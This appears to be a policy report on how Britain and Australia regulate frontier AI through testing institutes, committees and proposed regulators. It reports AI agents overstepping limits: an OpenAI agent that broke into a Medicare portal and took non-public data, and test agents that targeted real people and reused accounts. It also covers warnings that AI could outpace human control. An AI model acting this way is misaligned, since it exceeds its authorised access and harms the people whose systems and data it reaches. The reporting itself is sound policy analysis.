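In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when harm came to light. It said the AI Security Institute had world-class technical capacity but was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This gap remains even when developers cooperate fully, because no British authority has a power designed to hold back a release that the AI Security Institute has warned about.

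Others wanted the institute itself to be the regulator. The LabourList article called it well placed to be the "regulator of choice" because of its expertise, and ControlAI's licensing plan follows the same logic. Britain has a limited number of people who can evaluate a frontier model, and the civil service pays them less than the companies do. A separate regulator would have to compete with the institute for them.

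Licensing would change what those people do, though. By granting a licence, an official body tells the public that it considers a model safe enough to release. The institute has always declined to say this, and its tests are ill suited to show it. A licensing body would have to make that judgement constantly, and would have an interest in defending its past decisions. That seems a better reason for separating the two roles than the loss of trust, because it would still apply if the companies were happy with the arrangement.

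Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel also chairs, asked for something broader in September 2026. It wanted one independent regulator for the whole AI supply chain, with codes of practice and sanctions, and a ban on some uses such as subliminal techniques, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Higher-risk systems would face heavier duties. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* objects that existing law mostly applies when someone deploys an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. A regulator with this remit could address some of the unions' concerns about decisions at work. It would also have thousands of ordinary systems to supervise, and frontier testing might well become a small part of its work.

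Ministers did not choose between these designs. Their last formal position, from January 2025, was close to the Tony Blair Institute's. They supported a statutory institute whose relations with developers would remain voluntary.

### The ten gaps

Liam Byrne's Commons committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on the same day, and then heard from the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

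The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee also heard that the companies apply different safety thresholds, and that each company judges whether its own model meets them. According to SCL's summary of the evidence, former staff described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage people from speaking out.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report four weeks after that first session and published it on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names ten gaps in British protection and calls for a regulator separate from the institute. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

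Governments normally take up to two months to answer a select committee, so the formal reply would come in January 2027. Until then, the closest thing to an answer is the statement Downing Street issued on 30 November, when the prime minister gave evidence to MPs. The table compares the two.

| Gap | What the committee wants | Nearest item in the statement of 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits | The institute to publish details of new international standards for discussion |
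| Statutory access to models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators | An offer of the institute's help with evaluation |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The regulator can require it | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
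| Safety evidence before release | Mandatory assessments with independent scrutiny | None |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory, including near misses | Developers should report incidents quickly |
| Power to stop | The regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend a service | None |
| Releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards | AI kept out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility across the supply chain | None |
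| Whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns | None |

The committee's best argument is that voluntary cooperation works while the institute and a developer agree about a risk, but the developer's view prevails by default when they disagree. Ministers may find that acceptable, but the committee is right that someone accountable to Parliament should have made that choice openly.

Some of the proposed powers would be more useful than others because, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could suspend a service in Britain but would have little power over a training run in Texas. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since its headquarters and many of its staff are in London. Whistleblower protection would also be useful, because it would cover people who work in Britain even when the data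 centres are abroad.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights. A power to stop such a model therefore has to be used before release. The committee noted that Chinese developers publish many of these models, and a British regulator has very little influence over them.

The report also leaves out some details. The duties would fall on developers of "designated" high-risk systems, so much depends on who designates them and by what test. Rules on containment would have to cover government testers too, because agents in the institute's own tests targeted real people in July. Four weeks is a short time to design a regulator, although the committee could also draw on hearings from earlier in the year and describes this report as the first in a series.

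It presents the whole plan as good for business. It uses OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. It is plausible that safeguards would increase trust and that trust would increase adoption, but the £400 billion is the top of a range and estimates the possible benefit of AI, not how much a new regulator would raise or lower growth.

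### The institute's letter and the Manchester Compact

On Friday 27 November someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took services offline as a precaution. Three days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that the attackers had taken personal data, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

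He then read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before. In it, the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. It concluded, with the same caution, that AI might advance beyond people's ability to supervise and control it if nothing changed.

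The institute added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to the account of the letter in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence before legislating may get it too late.

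The letter is more cautious than some of the coverage. The Straits Times article attributes to the institute the words that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that Burnham said this himself after he had finished that quotation. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the jump could have been from five reports to fifty or from five hundred to five thousand, and organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI. Even so, the public warning is significant because it came from the government's own testers, who see models before release and depend on the goodwill of the companies they were warning about.

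Burnham offered four principles. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and might work inside the companies' laboratories. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

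At home he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions another £500 million from the Budget. That money covers cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier models, so it does not necessarily increase the institute's budget. The statement promises to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would be binding, but it would protect the targets of attacks and would not require developers to show anyone a model. The statement does not mention a frontier AI bill.

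Byrne welcomed the principles as an echo of his committee's report and asked whether the companies would go along with them. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. According to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. A company can want governments to intervene and still want to choose what an evaluator may publish, so it matters whether the third principle becomes a legal duty. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating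 in the country.

The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. The select committee had asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, and warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Parliament would still have to pass an act before the institute, or a new regulator, could use any compact to force a developer to hand over a model.

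## Australia: an institute set up to advise existing regulators

The Australian AI Safety Institute is a branch of the federal industry department. It tests AI models, watches for harm from AI systems already in use, and advises existing regulators, such as those for online safety, consumer protection and medical devices. Those regulators kept their powers, and the institute got none. The government chose this arrangement after abandoning its 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. In November 2026, however, it announced a regulator that could penalise companies (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

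### From announcement to opening day

Ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December, made it a key part of the government's approach to regulating AI. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) gives more detail. It contains internal briefings to ministers, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law.

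The briefings describe four teams. One looks for new risks and tracks harms that have already occurred. Another runs technical evaluations. A third advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies. The fourth handles requests from the rest of government and tracks what regulators do about the risks.

No legislation establishes the institute. The department planned to hire its head at the lowest of the three main grades of Australia's senior public service, which is normal for a branch head but leaves several layers of officials between the institute and the minister.

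Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, got the job in May 2026. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney on 7 July, Charlton said that Professor Paul Salmon would join her that month to lead safety science research, and that the team included people who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. The briefings don't state the total number of staff.

In November 2025 the department expected to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that the institute became operational on 2 June. A delay of about a month is small for a new government unit that had to recruit specialists and buy computing equipment over the Australian summer.

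### Its work so far

Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability" and gave it three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks, and to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. He said it had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

According to the Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us*, those partners include CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security. The directorate could be an especially valuable partner because it has classified knowledge of cyberattacks that outside laboratories lack.

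Charlton also described two research projects. The first, with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, studies what happens when many AI agents interact. He compared this to traffic, which can jam even when every driver follows the rules. There may be no one who can see or control the whole system, and a malicious instruction or one agent's mistake can spread to other agents. In the British institute's tests later that month, for example, agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the Australian and British institutes. It studies how people can check and oversee capable AI systems at scale. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

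By early December, the institute is not known to have published results from either project or an evaluation of a named frontier model. According to its website, Australia contributed to the international network's joint tests, which covered testing methods, how models perform in different languages, and the risk of agents leaking data, committing fraud or helping with cyberattacks. That description makes it hard to separate the institute's own work from that of the officials and researchers who represented Australia before the institute opened.

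Six months is also a short time to judge a testing body. The British institute took a while to publish much, even though it started with a taskforce's staff.

### The claim about compliance

Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Taken literally, this describes an enforcement agency, and some journalists read it that way. For example, *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2025) reported that a single organisation would coordinate the country's AI rules and make sure businesses followed them.

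A week later, the National AI Plan described the institute's role more carefully. Its chapter *Keep Australians safe*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, said the institute would support existing regulators with independent advice meant to ensure that companies complied. It left responsibility for identifying and dealing with harms to the regulators. In February 2026 a briefing to Charlton called the institute "not a compliance or enforcement body" and noted that it had no statutory powers.

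The press release seems to have overstated a modest plan. A briefing from the day before the announcement already defined the institute's job as monitoring, testing and sharing information, so the government is unlikely to have planned an enforcement agency and then dropped it.

A consumer regulator knows how to take a company to court but may have nobody who can test a language model properly. Even in an advisory role, the institute could supply the test evidence. It cannot make a regulator open a case, but it can record that an agency did nothing about a warning and raise the matter with ministers.

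Charlton sometimes described safeguards that the institute has no power to enforce. He told the Sydney forum that countries do not let aircraft fly without certifying them as airworthy, and should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure. Unlike an aviation authority, which can ground an aircraft, the institute cannot certify a model or keep one out of a power station.

The plan calls the advice "independent", which also needs some qualification. The institute's staff are public servants in a department that is trying to attract AI investment, and Ayres, the minister in charge, signed cooperation agreements with two of the companies whose models it might examine. Public service rules on conflicts of interest apply to the staff, but they do not stop a minister from preferring reassuring advice. Regulators that receive the advice may be better protected because they have their own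 legal duties.

### A chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice

Suppose the institute's testers pose as 14-year-olds and find that a popular chatbot gives them dangerous health advice. The evaluation team would save the conversations and repeat the test to see how often the chatbot does this. The team that deals with regulators would then decide which agency should get the evidence, based on what the chatbot said and how the company sells it.

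| What the testers find | Who could act | Under which law | What could prevent action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot encourages self-harm or an eating disorder | eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator | Industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 | No code covers that service or that kind of material |
| The company advertised it as safe for teenagers | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Australian Consumer Law | The regulator cannot show that the claim was misleading |
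| The company sells it for diagnosing or treating illness | Therapeutic Goods Administration | Medical device rules | The company never claimed a medical purpose |
| A general assistant wrongly says that two medicines are safe together | Nobody clearly | No law written for this case | A court would have to apply a general law in a new way |

The first case is the easiest because the codes are enforceable. When a code applies, the commissioner can direct the company to comply and seek a penalty in court if it refuses. She would probably want to repeat the tests first, because the company may have changed the model since the institute ran them.

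The last case may be the most common, because people ask general assistants about almost anything. A wrong answer could kill someone without being the kind of material that an online safety code covers, and the company may have made no promises about children or health. Consumer law might still apply. A Treasury review found that Australians have the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones, but that some rules needed clarification. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to bring a test case over one bad answer from a model that gives millions of good ones.

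If no law fits, the institute can tell the company and hope that it fixes the model. It can also tell ministers about the gap. Under the plan, regulators report gaps in the law to the institute, which advises the government on them. Parliament might then take a year or more to close the gap, and the chatbot could stay on sale during that time.

Parents might not hear about it from the institute either. The department decided it would not run an advice service for the public. The institute's findings reach businesses and the public mainly through the National AI Centre, another part of the department. The institute can publish research, and the eSafety Commissioner can issue her own warning, but no law in the example requires anyone to tell parents what the testers found.

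### Access to models

For a test like this, the institute needs only the version of the chatbot that children use, filters included, which it can get by opening an account. It needs much more help from a developer to find out what an unreleased model could do in a cyberattack with its filters off.

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute on AI capabilities and risks. Most of the text covers other matters, including energy, data centres, start-ups and the use of AI in the public service. Anthropic described the safety part more broadly in its own announcement, promising to share findings about its models and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The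 memorandum does not mention joint evaluations or access to models before release. It is not meant to have legal effect, so Anthropic could do more than the text provides for, or do nothing.

Microsoft's agreement followed on 23 April, with a more specific safety section. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company plans to discuss with the institute how to evaluate high-risk capabilities. The two also plan to study emotional dependency and overreliance among users of companion chatbots, particularly young people. This could help with the chatbot example, since a company knows things about how people use its products that an outside tester cannot easily see. The memorandum has no legal effect either, and it does not mention unreleased models.

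OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised after the company's models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation. It also contained OpenAI's main public commitment to Australia, which was to work with the country on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. The government has made no matching commitment.

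Charlton said in July that the institute was already "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and was testing the world's most powerful models. He did not name the models or say whether any were unreleased. Among foreign governments, only Britain had early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and none had early access to Mythos 5.1 in September, according to The Indian Express. Signing the April memorandum had not given Australia access to either model. The institute may have had unannounced early access to other models, but the public evidence suggests that it was testing released ones.

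Foreign institutes share expertise more readily than access to models. Charlton and his British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026 that covers information on frontier models, good practice in testing, and joint research. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two institutes may exchange staff. The agreement could save the Australians years of trial and error. It probably will not give them access to unreleased models, because the British institute gets those through its own agreements with developers, and its staff are bound by strict confidentiality rules.

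The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) provides for exchanges of information, testing tools and people. It does not authorise sharing security-classified information, which is likely to include the most detailed results on weapons and cyberattacks. The agreement involves no money, and either country can leave with six months' notice.

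### What the budget buys

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million a year after that. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year including overheads, A$7.5 million would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing or outside research.

The institute's staff are supposed to follow the capabilities of frontier models, monitor harm across the economy, advise regulators in very different fields, take part in international work and publish research. Conroy told the Sydney forum that she wanted to deal with immediate harms to Australians, especially the most vulnerable, as well as with frontier risks. Both aims are reasonable, but a month of work on companion chatbots leaves a specialist less time to test whether a model can hack into a bank.

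In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the institute a critical step but questioned whether it had enough money. She compared its budget with about A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute, A$50 million over five years for Canada's, and A$460 million for Britain's in the 2025 spending review. The British award is about 15 times the Australian total, though the two may cover different periods. She reported strong support at the forum for a significantly larger budget.

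Australia's budget for its institute is more usefully compared with those of Singapore and Canada than with that of Britain, which has chosen to lead the field. Canada spends about a third more a year than Australia, and Singapore almost 50% more. Australia's budget is not absurdly small by that standard, but its institute has an unusually broad job for the money.

More computing power alone would not solve the problem. A dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the British institute's hardest cyber range would cost only about $2,000 at the median price. The main expense was the five months of work to build the range. Australia can save some of that expense by using Inspect, the free British testing software, and borrowing methods from its partners. It still needs people who can tell when a test has gone wrong, and it has to compete with the AI companies for them.

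Weatherall also wanted Parliament to pass a digital duty of care, a general legal duty on online services to protect their users from harm. This could help with the general assistant in the chatbot example. A regulator could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care without first finding a code that covered the answer, a power that a larger budget for the institute would not provide.

The government is not known to have directly answered the complaint about money. Charlton had defended the wider design in his speech, arguing that regulators who already understand their sectors can apply rules faster than a new system could. This argument is persuasive for medical devices and misleading advertising, where laws and investigators already exist. It is much less persuasive for a frontier model that might help with a cyberattack, because none of the regulators he named is responsible for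 checking such models before release.

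## Australia: how unions, companies, the public and a security breach changed the plan

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory rules for AI. It dropped them in 2025, promised different ones in July 2026, and added a safety regulator to the plan that November. The 2024 rules would have covered anyone who built or used AI in a high-risk setting. The new ones would cover large data centres and the companies behind frontier models. Unions, companies, artists, economists and safety campaigners lobbied throughout. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. By early December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill.

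### Ten guardrails, proposed and dropped

Ed Husic, then industry minister, published a paper in September 2024 that proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails would have required organisations to test their systems, manage the risks, make sure people could intervene, tell the public when AI played a part in a decision, and let those affected challenge it. Organisations would also have had to keep records and show through a formal assessment that they complied. The paper proposed treating the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk too.

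The Australian Government (2024) allowed four weeks for comments, until 4 October, and offered businesses a voluntary standard in the meantime. Husic gave public opinion as his reason: "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened."

A Senate committee on AI backed the most demanding of the paper's options. Its recommendations, in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), included a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, which would list general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk. The Finance Sector Union supported the law, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*.

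Artists' organisations were more interested in another part of the report, which called for laws to protect creative work and for payment when developers train on it. In Mumbrella's *Parliamentary committee recommends laws to stop the theft of Australia’s creative*, Erin Madeley, who runs the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, called the big developers' claim to be acting in the public interest "farcical". The Copyright Agency (2024), which collects licence fees for writers and publishers, also welcomed the report.

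Pressure for lighter regulation grew in 2025. In July Scott Farquhar, the Atlassian co-founder who chaired the Tech Council of Australia, called for a copyright exception that would let AI companies mine text and data. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in an interim report that ministers pause work on the guardrails until they had finished looking for gaps in existing law. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, instead asked for an AI act, an authority to oversee AI, and enforceable agreements between employers and staff on how to introduce AI in the workplace.

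Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister after the May 2025 election. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), later wrote that ministers had "dumped" plans for a dedicated act like the European Union's.

The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, endorsed this approach and called for technology-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, with considerable uncertainty, and warned that badly designed regulation could slow adoption. The estimate gives ministers a good reason to want businesses to use AI, but it doesn't measure how much the guardrails would have reduced the gain.

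In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources confirmed that the government had already ruled out the copyright exception the technology industry wanted. That decision gave artists what they cared about most, but the unions that wanted an AI act did not get one.

The Australian Government took more than 16 months to answer the Senate committee. In its reply of 1 April 2026, it described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity (Australian Government, 2026). The comparison suits a policy of leaving each regulator to handle AI in its own field, although governments have safety laws specifically for electricity.

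### An institute that almost everyone could welcome

A week before the plan, ministers had announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, which would test models and advise existing regulators. Safety campaigners had the clearest claim to have asked for it. They had been calling for an institute since 2023, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). Three months before the announcement, the campaign group Good Ancestors (2025) had told the government that the lack of an institute was limiting the country's understanding of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, called an institute one of the key measures experts wanted. He and his allies described the announcement as a "great start" but warned that the institute's success would depend on its leadership and on keeping to its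 mission.

The ACTU also welcomed the institute, although it had asked for much more: an act and an authority. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell praised the government's commitment to give the institute "the capability to hold developers accountable". The institute never had that power, although the ministers' announcement had suggested it would. Microsoft Australia's Mark Anderson, quoted by Dudley-Nicholson, said independent expert advice would be critical to making effective AI rules.

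Unions could see the institute as a first step towards enforcement, campaigners as a team for frontier risks, and a large developer as a source of sound advice. This probably made the decision easy for ministers, but it also makes the groups' warm reception poor evidence that any of them got what it wanted. In April 2026, before the institute had opened, the ACTU joined a call for "immediate" regulation of AI.

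### The turn of 15 July 2026

In a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and promised a set of mandatory Australian Standards for AI and a bill early in 2027 (Albanese, 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*). The same day he set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work, which had until then been done "issue-by-issue, sector by sector".

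Most of the detail concerned data centres. In March the government had published non-binding expectations for them. The standards would oblige new large data centres to pay for their own power supply and grid connection, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and limit their water use. Albanese also promised that no company would be able to train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist having control, including over the price.

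He gave three main reasons. The first was Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which he said more than 20 countries had copied or were copying. He asked his audience to imagine the difference if governments had imposed such limits a decade earlier. The second was bargaining power. AI companies need land, energy and computing power, so Australia can set terms, but only before they build. The third was sovereignty, because a country that always depends on "someone else, somewhere else" will always be vulnerable.

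The bargaining argument works well for deciding where a data centre goes. It is less convincing for later regulation, because a company that has paid for a data centre cannot move it and has more to lose by leaving. Control over sites is also different from control over models, since a company can sell a chatbot in Australia and run it on servers abroad.

The ACTU was one of several groups that had asked for parts of this package. It had wanted the data centre expectations to be mandatory, and had called for years for one part of government to coordinate AI policy. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM’s AI intervention* (2026), secretary Sally McManus called the move towards mandatory rules "a win for workers". She said Australians distrusted AI because they saw no clear benefit to working people. She also praised the government for refusing to exempt technology companies from paying for copyrighted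 work.

Anthropic had linked its investment in Australia to certainty about copyright policy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). Albanese answered that clear rules and faster approvals would attract investors. Belinda Dennett of the industry body Data Centres Australia told Information Age that the laws could attract or deter investment, depending on the detail.

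Researchers quoted in the same article were pleased but wanted more. Kimberlee Weatherall, the law professor who had questioned the institute's budget, said it was clear that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". She asked how the government planned to pay for local models and public computing power. Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought the speech gave very little detail about public investment.

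The July announcement included little about frontier safety. The Australian Government's media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, listed safety with energy and water among the requirements that companies would have to meet, but did not explain it. Five days earlier, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had given a better sign of what was coming. He indicated that new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement were under consideration, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on independent MP Kate Chaney's website.

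The following week six ministers published the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The priorities covered AI in the workplace, privacy, a digital duty of care, government use of automated decisions, and shops' use of personal data to set a different price for each customer (Fraser, 2026). These are mostly everyday harms. The priorities addressed AI at work, which the standards largely left out, but did not include the enforceable agreements that unions had asked for.

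### What the public wanted

Surveys had long shown public support for more AI regulation. The *AI Policy Whitepaper* compiles earlier findings that 81% of Australians think the government should play a stronger role in overseeing AI, and that nine in ten want the country to help lead its international governance. 96% of consumers have concerns about AI, including its misuse by scammers. Yet 49% of employees use AI at work, so many of the people who want more oversight presumably use it themselves.

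It is hard to tell from the figures which rules people would choose. People worried about scams, a new data centre nearby or loss of human control can all want the government to do more. A frontier safety law would do most for those worried about loss of control, while the July announcement was mainly aimed at those worried about data centres.

Albanese described public support as a "social licence" that companies have to earn. By November, the companies faced a growing backlash over their ethics and the environmental effects of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

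### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Some reports give the US date, 18 June.

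OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept its access. Albanese later called the direct effects minor, but the long delay before anyone told his office was more damaging.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
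| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company then took at least 29 days to report it, and sent the report to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. The government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the institute, although tracking harm from AI systems is one of the institute's main jobs.

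A law requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they knew about them would have cut the delay by about a month. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the incident. That would require a duty to watch agents while they run. Australia also needs one office to receive reports and pass them to the people who have to act.

The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. Ministers tabled the documents on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Without it, the public might not have learned about the nine days.

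### The October hearing and the committee's letter

Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on AI in August, before anyone in government knew of the breach that would give the committee a much more urgent subject. The committee's remit centred on innovation, productivity, barriers to adoption and the workforce, and also covered copyright, consumer protection and national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

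OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the inquiry in early October. He repeated the apology the company had published in September and said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would support a mandatory system for reporting similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short". Kwon's support made it harder for other developers to call a reporting duty unworkable, though by then OpenAI was in a weak position to oppose one.

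On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice in a letter. Members wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. They also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Other recommendations included an immediate review of how the government protects its data, a review of copyright settings and a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI.

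The next day, a dispute broke out over the letter's independence. One senator was worried about interference, and the government was accused of vetting the text, according to AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). If officials did help shape the letter, ministers could later cite advice that the government had partly written. But the committee was bipartisan, with opposition senator Jonno Duniam as co-chair, so it is less likely that the government dictated the contents.

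### The regulator of 10 November

On 10 November Albanese and three senior ministers announced that the coming AI standards would also cover safety at frontier companies. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
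- identify and manage serious risks from models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes

The law firm found that each duty matched a recommendation in the committee's letter. It also pointed out that ministers had not said how the law would define a frontier company, what would count as an incident, or what "rapidly" meant. Government documents describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, but a company cannot tell from that description whether the law would cover it.

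When Albanese called Australia a "first mover", the European Union already had binding duties for developers of the most capable models, and California required them to report critical safety incidents. The description better fits the July plan to put data centres and AI training under one national framework.

Under the November plan, Australia would separate its tester from its regulator, as a British parliamentary committee recommended for the UK eight days later. According to Information Age, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments and the regulator would handle enforcement. The assessments would be a large new job for the institute, a branch with about A$7.5 million a year. They would also change its dealings with developers, who would know that an assessment could lead to a penalty. ACS chief executive Prins Ralston asked where the plan provided for people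 to do the testing, and how anyone would know they were capable of it.

On the same day, the government released and accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach. The prime minister's department led the review. One recommendation was to consider time-limited reporting of agent-driven cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Another was to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses.

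The review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, which matters when an AI agent chose its own method. Deciding what counts as reasonable would be difficult, because current safeguards often fail even at companies that take them seriously.

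It is unclear whether the June breach was a crime under existing law, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The federal police said in early November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Some Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

The government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Defence minister Richard Marles said the report made clear that Australia had really good cyber protections. Outsiders cannot check his claim, and there was at least one weakness, since an agency left a warning unread for a day and a half.

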